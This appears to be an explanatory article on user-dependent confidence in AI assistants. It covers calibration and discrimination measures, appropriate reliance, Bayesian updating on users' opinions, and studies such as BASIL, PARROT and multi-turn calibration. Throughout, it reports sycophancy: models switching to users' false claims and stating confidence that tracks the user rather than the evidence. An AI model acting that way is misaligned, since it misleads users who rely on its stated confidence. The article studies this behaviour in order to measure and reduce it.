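# User-dependent AI confidence and appropriate human reliance

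## Stated confidence, calibration and appropriate reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually convey how confident they are in their answers, and people use that signal to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or ignore it. Machine-learning researchers study whether this confidence matches the assistant's accuracy, while psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction study how people respond to it. Both groups face the problem that an assistant's confidence can depend on who is asking, because the user's own opinions are part of the text it responds to.

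Suppose two people ask an assistant which planet in the solar system has the hottest surface. The first adds that she is certain it is Venus, which is correct. The second is just as certain that it is Mercury, because Mercury is closest to the Sun. The assistant replies to the first that yes, it is Venus, and that it is 95% sure. It replies to the second that yes, it is Mercury, and that it is 95% sure. Both people leave more certain than they came. (The case is invented, and the question is an easy one. How far real models move in this way is a matter for measurement.)

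*User-dependent confidence* is stated confidence that varies, for the same question, with what the user has said or who the user appears to be. Some of this variation is justified, because a user's opinion can be evidence about the answer. It isn't justified in the planet case, because the AI states 95% confidence in each of two answers that cannot both be true.

### What an assistant states and what it computes

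*Stated confidence* is how sure an assistant says or sounds that its answer is correct. An assistant can express it with a number ("95%"), a hedge ("I think", "probably") or its tone, which includes flat assertion and even the length of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

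Users normally never see the internal signals behind a large language model's wording. The model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to the model can read off the probability it gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D". If the model states that it is "90%" confident in its answer, that figure is not necessarily the internal probability.

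A language model's stated confidence is mostly a poor guide to its internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 openly available models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. They then compared these ratings with the probabilities the models had assigned to the chosen answers. Across individual questions in eight classification tasks, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. Adding remarks that expressed an attitude, such as approval or criticism, raised the stated ratings but did not bring them closer to the internal probabilities.

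*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its willingness to stand by an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is true. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it then chose between sending that answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". In nearly every combination of model and question set, the stated rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probability of the answer's token, after a correction for general over- or underconfidence, predicted the two about equally well in most cases.

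Token probabilities, the internal signal, can be badly off too, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and earlier studies disagree about whether they or stated confidence better predict correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the better predictor can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Chat users see only stated confidence, so the dispute has no practical relevance for them.

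### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers an assistant gives at 80%, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly from a finite set of answers, so the usual practice is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

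$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf that bin's accuracy and average confidence. With invented figures for an assistant that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
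| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Zhang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.19 for the stated confidence of base models, which are trained only to continue text. Calibration was worse, at 0.29, for models further trained to follow instructions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so a given value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also pools all users' questions, so an assistant can have a low ECE overall while being overconfident with some users and underconfident with others.

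Confidence can also be well calibrated without helping a user decide whether to rely on a particular answer. The assistant in the table got 70 of its 100 questions right. If it attached "70%" to every answer, its ECE would drop from 0.10 to zero, since 70% of the answers are correct, but users could no longer use the number to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Its confidence would lack *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

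The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The assistant in the table scores about 0.57, which is weak, and the constant 70% scores exactly 0.5. A model can also have the reverse problem, with good discrimination but poor calibration. If it gave 55% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its AUC would be 1 and its calibration would be terrible, but anyone who learned this pattern could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

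In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) review published results on factual questions and find that AUC values for confidence signals cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

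Discrimination can also be lost when a model explains its answer to a reader. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and then judged how likely each answer was to be right reached an AUC of about 0.6. These are old models, but the gap illustrates that a model's internal confidence doesn't help users unless its words convey it.

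### Trust, reliance and when reliance is appropriate

Research on automation has distinguished trust from reliance since at least *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people misuse some machines and refuse to use others. Trust, in their account, is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which with an AI assistant means acting on its answer. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether a person relies on the machine.

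Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) points out that a person may follow a model they don't trust because they lack the background to decide for themselves. Someone else may reach the model's answer by their own reasoning, and an experimenter who measures reliance by counting agreements will wrongly count this as reliance.

Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, and both high and low trust can lead to errors. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose written cases with advice from a simulated AI and report their trust after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Accepting a wrong answer from the assistant is *over-reliance*, and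 rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the assistant's answer when it is right and keeping one's own when the assistant is wrong.

Measuring it takes some care. The obvious method is to count how often people end up with the AI's answer when it is right and how often they avoid it when it is wrong. But a person who already had the right answer, and then saw the AI repeat it, has shown no judgement about the AI at all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a first answer, show the advice, and ask for a final answer. They then keep only the cases where one party started out right and the other wrong, which gives two rates:

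- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose that in 30 cases a person's initial answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 21 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and the nine cases where she kept her wrong answer are under-reliance. In another 10 cases, her initial answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong. She keeps her answer in four of them, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%, and the six cases where she switched are over-reliance.

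Over these 40 disagreements she gets 25 answers right. She would have got 10 right alone, so the AI helped her a lot, but she would have got 30 right by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when a person and AI together outperform either one alone, and she fails that standard. The standard is demanding. In their own experiment, people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a classifier that was right on half of the reviews shown. The group that saw the advice without explanations switched to the classifier's answer in 29.59% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer in 71.87% of the cases where they should have. This group did no better with the AI than without it.

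These two rates leave out cases where the user and the assistant agree from the start. The man who believes in Mercury, hears "Mercury" from the assistant and keeps his answer enters neither rate, and an assistant that agreed with every user would leave no cases to count. This omission matters more for a chat assistant, which often has the user's first guess, than for the hotel-review classifier, which judged only the text of the review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the Schemmer rates and ten that used the older count of final answers. The older count includes the Mercury case as over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether the assistant influenced a man who was already wrong.

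### Sycophancy and the meaning of "I am sure"

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with or please the user beyond what the evidence supports. An assistant should change its answer if a user points out an arithmetic slip, but changing it because the user sounded annoyed is sycophantic. The term describes behaviour, whatever the motive. An assistant can also be sycophantic in its stated confidence while keeping the same answer. In the planet case, it could tell both people that the answer is Venus, but at 95% to the woman who agreed and 60% to the man who didn't. If his certainty was no evidence about planets, the drop to 60% would be sycophantic.

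A misleading claim of 95% confidence wastes only a little time if the user can check the answer, but many users can't. Steyvers and colleagues tested people on multiple-choice questions, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge, and in 82% of responses they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model scored 39% on the same questions. Assistants also tend to give people little to check an answer against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from real chat logs in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The assistant's answer invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but included a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, though some will have looked elsewhere, which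 the logs don't record.

Someone in that position can still use a rule of thumb, such as acting on an answer when the AI says "I am sure" and looking up everything else. The rule works as long as answers given with "I am sure" are equally likely to be right whatever the user typed beforehand. If the AI also says "I am sure" whenever the user has sounded certain, the phrase will appear most often on questions that the user already feels no need to look up, including those where the user is wrong.

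Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model can meet that standard even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the standard is more attainable than perfect discrimination. But the planet case shows that the definition needs to specify how the question is worded when it is asked again. The man may well get Mercury every time he repeats his question in his own words, but he gets Venus if he uses the woman's words.

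## When an assistant's confidence should change with the user

The two people in the planet case offered only their certainty, which was no reason to give them different answers. But many users know something relevant. If a patient mentions that a rash appeared the day after starting a new medicine, the likely cause changes, and an assistant that stuck to its earlier estimate would be less useful.

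To define user-dependent confidence exactly, write $c(a \mid q, u)$ for the confidence an assistant states in answer $a$ to question $q$ when the user is in condition $u$. The condition covers everything the user has said besides the question, and anything that suggests who they are. Confidence is user-dependent if, for the same question and the same answer,

$$c(a \mid q, u) \neq c(a \mid q, u') \quad \text{for some conditions } u \text{ and } u'.$$

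Comparing an assistant's confidence across users requires holding the answer fixed. Both people in the planet case heard "95%", but for different answers, so the assistant's confidence in Venus was 95% with the woman and at most 5% with the man.

### Evidence, opinion, displeasure and wording

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified shift. It is easiest to use with odds, where 70% becomes 7 to 3:

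$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{user says this} \mid a \text{ is right})}{P(\text{user says this} \mid a \text{ is wrong})}$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an assistant puts the chance of appendicitis at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7 (all figures in this example are invented). The user might then do one of four things.

- **Supply evidence.** She reports a scan result that occurs in 80% of people with appendicitis and 10% of people without it. The ratio is 8, the odds become 24 to 7, and confidence should rise to 77%.
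- **Supply only an opinion.** She says "I think it's appendicitis". If she is a doctor who would say so in 60% of true cases and 15% of the others, the ratio is 4 and confidence should rise to 63%. If she is a worried parent who would say so in 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence should rise to only 39%.
- **Supply only displeasure.** She says that the answer is useless. If she would be just as annoyed whether or not it was appendicitis, the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 30%.
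- **Need different wording.** The assistant says "about 30%" to the doctor and "it could be, but probably not" to the parent. The probability is the same.

It can be hard to tell whether only the wording has changed. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, propose asking what someone who spoke those words would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. If "about 30%" and "probably not" both imply a price near 30 cents, the assistant has changed only its wording. If the parent's version implies 10 cents, the stated confidence has changed too.

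Opinions are the difficult case, because the assistant has to estimate how often someone like the user would say such a thing when it was false. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept Bayes' rule as the correct way to learn from other people's degrees of belief, but note that applying it requires a view about every opinion a person might turn out to hold. This is hard for an assistant, which usually doesn't know even basic facts about the user, such as whether they are a doctor.

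### Calibration within user groups

Nobody can see the likelihood ratio an assistant ought to have used, but its results can be checked over many conversations. Within each user condition $u$, answers given at confidence $c$ should be right a share $c$ of the time:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c,\ \text{user condition} = u) = c$$

*Calibration within user groups* is stricter than ordinary calibration because an assistant's confidence must match its accuracy in each group, not just overall. Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, half to users who already favoured the answer and half to users who opposed it. If 70 answers in the first group and 90 in the second are right, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, but it is overconfident with users who agree with it and underconfident with those who don't.

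The groups must depend on things the assistant could have known when it answered. A researcher can group users by whether they favour the answer, but not by whether they are mistaken, because no assistant could be calibrated on a group picked out by looking up the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the same point about single answers in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

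*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the test for a model and a person who exchange numerical predictions. Its condition, *conversation calibration*, requires the model's predictions to be right on average for each combination of its current prediction and the person's last one. A Bayesian with a correct prior always satisfies this, but the condition is much easier to meet than full Bayesian reasoning because it ignores the rest of the conversation. If both sides meet it, they provably come to agree in most cases, on predictions more accurate than either began with. The guarantee is loose, allowing up to 1,000 messages to reach agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of conversations. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes a related condition, which calibrates a model's confidence at each level of the user's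 confidence so that a rational user can make optimal decisions with it.

Some common situations are harder than the appendicitis example.

A physician's diagnosis is strong evidence if she has examined the patient. It is weaker if she has read only the notes she pasted into the chat, because the assistant has read them too. A physician may also give her opinion as part of an instruction. Botas and colleagues imagine a doctor who asserts that the symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. An assistant that reads the symptoms differently should say so, even though the doctor didn't ask for its view.

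**Someone types only "are you sure?"** People probably ask this a little more often after wrong answers. If they ask it after 18% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones (invented figures again), an assistant that was 90% confident in its answer should drop to 86%. If a user asks it after every answer, the assistant's confidence shouldn't drop. The question is a good reason to check the working, and a larger change is justified if the assistant finds a mistake.

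An assistant should change its confidence less when a user says "Maybe Mercury, but I'm really not sure" than when a user says "definitely Mercury", provided that users who sound surer are right more often. If they aren't, the assistant should give both remarks the same weight. A user who is exactly undecided between two answers should not change the assistant's confidence at all.

If a child and a researcher ask the same question and neither has offered an opinion, the assistant should give both the same probability and change only the wording. The answers can differ if the two users mean different things by the same words. A child who asks whether a chemical is safe may want to know about touching it, while a researcher may be asking about storage.

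### BASIL: how much extra weight does the user get?

When an assistant moves towards a user's view, part of the shift may be ordinary learning from another person's opinion. To separate out this part, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of an outcome, given some evidence, in three conditions: with nobody's opinion, with a named third party's prediction of the outcome, and with the same prediction from the user. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The difference in probability between the second and third conditions is the effect of the opinion being the user's.

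All six models shifted more when the view came from the user than when it came from a stranger. When asked directly for a percentage, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by an extra 0.069 in log-odds and GPT-4o mini by an extra 0.075, either of which would take a probability of 50% to about 52%. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters moved by an extra 1.163, enough to go from 50% to 76%. For GPT-4o mini, most of the total shift also occurred with the stranger (0.323 out of 0.398), and without that condition all of it would have looked like sycophancy. A model that also gives strangers too much weight will look better in this comparison than it should.

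BASIL's second measure is how consistent a model's final probability is with its own other estimates. Each model also estimated how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule gives the final probability these estimates imply, and the model's *Bayesian error* is the distance between that probability and the one it gave. Adding the user's opinion changed the average error across all questions only slightly, by between −0.032 and +0.059 on the probability scale. This average hides two opposite effects. When a model had already adjusted too much for the evidence and then moved further towards the user's opinion, the error rose, by 0.213 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. When a model had adjusted too little, the user's opinion moved it closer to the probability implied by Bayes' rule, and Mistral 7B's error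 fell by 0.355.

The rise in error is true by definition, because raising a probability that is already too high makes it less accurate. The fall in error shows that a sycophantic shift can make a probability more accurate by accident. However, the target probability is based only on the evidence and gives the user's opinion no weight, so the measure can't show how far a model *should* move for a user who has relevant knowledge.

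Atwell and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. Their first method adjusts the model's initial probabilities to match real outcomes, then multiplies the final odds by the same factor that corrected the initial odds. If a model initially gives a probability of 80% where 60% would be accurate, and gives 90% after seeing the evidence, the corrected final probability is 77%. Adjusting both probabilities reduced the Bayesian error, but adjusting only the initial one increased it because the final one still reflected the old starting point.

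They also trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers. The extra weight for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the weight for the stranger rose from about zero to 0.657, so the model had mostly learned to treat the user and the stranger alike. Training it instead to prefer the more consistent of two answers lowered the user's extra weight to 0.408.

### Is it reasonable for an unsure model to give way?

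A defender of the models could argue that much apparent sycophancy is sensible deference. Suppose a user is four times as likely to disagree when the assistant's answer is wrong as when it is right. If the user disagrees, an assistant that was 95% sure should drop to 83% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% sure should drop to 27% and switch. An experimenter who counts switches without knowing how sure the model was will therefore mistake some good reasoning for sycophancy.

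Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, first measured how sure the models were. They asked six open models each ten-option question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times. The spread of the answers gave the model's *entropy*, which is 0 bits if it always picks the same option and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. They then gave the model four of the options, let it choose, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked for a final decision. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested option.

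| Questions | Seven-model average, entropy zero | Seven-model average, entropy above zero | GPT-5.4, entropy zero | GPT-5.4, entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models gave way more often when they were unsure, as the defender would predict. Llama 3.3 70B was the most extreme case. On economics questions, it switched 7.0% of the time when its answers had been unanimous and 77.2% when they hadn't. But models also switched when they had given the same answer every time, which Guo, Yan and colleagues call pure sycophancy. That label is a little too strong, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. If it is often consistently wrong about rare diseases, it has reason to listen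 to a specialist. In these runs, though, the user was not a specialist, and the prompt only asked the model to consider another option, without endorsing it.

They also compared this neutral wording with an assertive one ("I believe the correct answer is...") and an authoritative one, in which an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had reviewed the question and suggested the option. Models generally switched more often as the claimed authority rose. On economics questions, Mistral and Qwen did so even where their answers had been unanimous, while authority affected GPT-5.4 only when it was unsure. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to Bayes' rule. But since every suggestion was wrong, the experiment can't show whether deferring to experts would have made the models more accurate overall.

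Shapira and colleagues make the best case that models change their answers because a source seems reliable, rather than to gain approval. They tested newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. Models followed a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval.

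Two findings suggest that this deference is not fully justified. In the same experiments, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person without credentials. Models have also changed their confidence too much when researchers could calculate the correct change. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it the answer of a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, which let them calculate the correct shift for every question. With its own first answer hidden, Gemma moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. If it was initially less than 77% confident, it switched more often than not even when the adviser's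 stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

Chat assistants can normally see their earlier answers. When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched 39% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden, and it ended up slightly overconfident in its first answer. It still overreacted to the advice by a factor of about 2, but seeing its own answer had raised its confidence for no good reason, which partly offset the overreaction. The advice came from another model, so the exact factors may not apply to advice from users.

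Uncertainty therefore explains some of why models defer to users, but models still give unsupported opinions too much weight. Making them more stubborn is a poor remedy. Shapira and colleagues tested models on a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted suggestions from reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told models to resist the user lowered both rates. Botas and colleagues warn that an assistant that never changes its answer can get an excellent score on their own sycophancy measure. Such an assistant would fail the test of calibration within user groups wherever users know something.

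### Independent and pooled confidence

Even an assistant that updates perfectly can mislead the person it is talking to. Suppose a user is 70% sure that a claim is true. The assistant has separate evidence that would, on its own, also justify 70%. Assume that the claim was as likely as not before either of them learned anything. In odds, the two together give

$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9}, \quad \text{or } \frac{49}{58} \approx 84\%.$$

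Easwaran and colleagues defend this rule for combining two people's degrees of belief, $p$ and $q$: $pq / (pq + (1-p)(1-q))$. They call the effect *synergy* because the result can be higher than either person's initial degree of belief. Two people who reach the same conclusion on separate grounds have more reason to believe it together than either has alone.

So the assistant says "84%", and the figure is correct. The user takes it for the assistant's separate opinion and combines it with her own 70%:

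$$\frac{49}{9} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{343}{27}, \quad \text{or } \frac{343}{370} \approx 93\%.$$

She has counted her own opinion twice. If she reports her new confidence and the assistant combines it with the same evidence again, the assistant's confidence will reach 97%, although neither of them has learned anything since the start.

The mistake also occurs when the user and the assistant disagree. If the user is 70% confident and the assistant's evidence points the other way with equal strength, the correct combined figure is 50%. A user who takes "50%" as the assistant's separate opinion will conclude that the assistant doesn't know and stay at 70%, so its evidence has no effect on her confidence.

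| User's own confidence | Assistant's evidence alone | Correct combination | After the user counts herself twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

*Independent confidence* leaves out the user's opinion so that she can add it herself, while *pooled confidence* already includes it. The 70% and 30% in the second column are independent, and the 84% and 50% in the third are pooled. A user who knows which kind she is getting can reach the right answer from either: she multiplies her own odds by independent confidence, converted to odds, or uses pooled confidence as it is.

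Measuring calibration within groups of users tests pooled confidence. Among users who are 70% sure and whose assistant has evidence that alone supports 70% confidence, the claim will be true 84% of the time, so an assistant that reports its independent 70% will look underconfident. Independent confidence should instead be calibrated across all users, and it shouldn't change when the user's opinion does. Neither check can detect double counting, because the assistant's number is correct and the user makes the mistake when combining it with their own opinion.

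Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) show in *Updating on the evidence of others* that multiplying odds is right only if the two bodies of evidence are separate. If the claim did not start at even odds, the shared starting odds also have to be divided out once. When two people have the same information, a weighted average of their log-odds is more suitable. With equal weights, 70% and 70% average to 70%. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List with this distinction between private and shared information. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) works out a mixed case, in which the best rule moves from multiplying towards averaging as people share more of their observations.

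Users and assistants often share evidence. The user may have formed her view from a web page that was also in the assistant's training data, or from the assistant's own answer the day before. If she pastes in a scan result and says it makes her 70% sure, an assistant that ignores her opinion but reads the scan and also reaches 70% isn't giving her an independent estimate, because both estimates rely on the same scan.

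An assistant therefore has to say which kind of confidence it is giving and the evidence behind it. If it says "Leaving your view aside, I'd say 70%, based on two trials you haven't mentioned," the user can add her own opinion. If it says "Taking your view into account, 84%," she knows her opinion is already included. If it says only "84%," she has to guess, and she may count her opinion twice and end up at 93%.

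## How models' confidence moves when users speak

The direct way to measure user-dependent confidence is to ask a model the same question with different remarks from the user, then compare the confidence ratings it states for the same answer. Few studies do this. Most measure how often the model changes its answer, and many of those that track confidence infer it from token probabilities, which chat users never see. The most detailed experiments also use fairly small open models, because researchers can inspect their internal signals. A reported change in "confidence" under user pressure may therefore be a change in the internal signals of a model that few people ask for advice.

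### The user suggests an answer

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) was the first study of how sycophancy affects confidence estimates. A simulated user asked a question and suggested either the right answer or a random wrong one. In some runs the user added that they were about 20% or 80% sure. The models answered factual and reasoning questions and forecast how unfinished conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would produce a deal.

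Accuracy followed the user. The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with no suggestion, when the user gave no level of certainty.

| Model | Task | Every suggestion wrong | Every suggestion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forecasting | −45.4 | +31.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Forecasting | −39.2 | +41.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Forecasting | −38.5 | +28.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | Forecasting | −21.0 | +18.0 |
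| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions | −16.4 | +19.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Questions | −6.8 | +30.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Questions | −19.7 | +30.2 |

The user's stated certainty made little difference. When the suggestions were wrong, Qwen2 72B lost 20.2 points in forecasting if the user claimed to be 80% sure and 17.4 points if the user claimed to be 20% sure. Mixtral lost 36.3 and 35.3 points, and Mistral 7B lost slightly more when the user hedged. On the factual and reasoning questions, each model lost 2 to 3 points less when the user hedged. This sensitivity is far too weak, although Sicilia and colleagues call it promising. Someone who is 20% sure that a deal will happen thinks it probably won't, so a model that interpreted the remark literally would move away from the suggested answer.

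Their second question was whether confidence estimates remain accurate after a suggestion. They measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. They took confidence from the model's own rating or its token probabilities, then statistically rescaled it into a probability of being right. The study therefore doesn't show how far the raw stated numbers moved.

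In forecasting, the estimates became more accurate after users made suggestions without saying how certain they were, with Brier scores improving by 0.015 to 0.134. The gain was largest when every suggestion was right or every suggestion was wrong, probably because such groups are easy to score well on. The rescaling was refitted for each mix of users, and if a model gets nearly everything wrong, low confidence in every answer is well calibrated, even though it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

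Estimates also varied with the user's certainty. The clearest case was a group of simulated users who were themselves calibrated, so that suggestions made at "20% sure" were right 20% of the time. Compared with no suggestion, the Brier score improved by about 0.01 when these users were 80% sure and worsened by 0.007 to 0.019 when they were 20% sure. The effects are small, but they run in an unhelpful direction, because a hesitant user has the most need for an accurate estimate from the assistant. (Sicilia and colleagues also propose a correction, SyRoUP, which adds the user's behaviour to the rescaling step.)

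In the same study, annotators read Qwen2's explanations of its negotiation forecasts and rated how likely they would be to change their own opinion. Half of the explanations came from runs in which a user, whom the annotators couldn't see, had suggested a wrong answer. Annotators rated these slightly lower than the rest when they also saw the model's numerical confidence and slightly higher when they didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion, so a colleague who is forwarded such an answer has almost no way of knowing that it started as a user's guess.

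Many newer models resist a suggestion of this kind much better. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who is confident that option B is correct. Their headline measure is the share of final answers that match the false claim. It overstates the user's influence, because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen that wrong option by itself. Their counts also allow a stricter measure, the share of answers that *switched* to the claim:

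| Model | Matched the claim | Switched to the claim | Change in probability of right answer | Change in probability of claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94% | 76% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 71% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 38% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 8% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 7% | not given | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 4% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
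| GPT-5 | 4% | 1% | not given | not given |

Among the well-known models, GPT-4 failed most strikingly. It gave an average probability of 94.8% to the wrong answers it took from the user, compared with 86.9% for its correct answers. GPT-4.1 barely changed. Celebi and colleagues took the probabilities from answer tokens and didn't ask any model to state its confidence, so for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the test shows only their answers.

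How often the models' answers matched a user's false claim also depended on the subject. GPT-4 matched the claim on 94% of questions about international law but only 43% of those about elementary mathematics. GPT-5 matched it on 9% of questions about global facts and on none about elementary mathematics. Models seem to defer more where they have less to check a claim against, which would be reasonable if some of the claims were true, but in this test all of them were false.

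The grammar of a user's remark also affects sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) scores sycophancy for statements, commands and questions that convey different levels of commitment to an answer. On a set of everyday moral disputes, questions produced the lowest scores in every model. When a question conveyed high commitment, Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku leaned away from the user's view. This is also a bias, because the model would express too little confidence in the user's view when the user is right.

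### The user objects to an answer

Users can make suggestions before a model answers or object afterwards. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the model's confidence is still accurate after an objection. It uses ECE@T, the expected calibration error computed only from the answers given at turn $T$, so ECE@1 measures calibration before the user objects and ECE@2 measures it afterwards.

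In one experiment, a model answered a question and then received a persuasive message, chosen at random from a set that used various strategies. The main confidence measure was *sequence likelihood*, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA questions, the error in this measure rose from 6.43% to 26.41% after the message. The error in the model's stated confidence started higher and rose by about as much, from 21.96% to 41.72%. On the same questions, the error in stated confidence rose from 43.58% to 58.23% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 26.41% to 30.92% for Gemma 2 9B.

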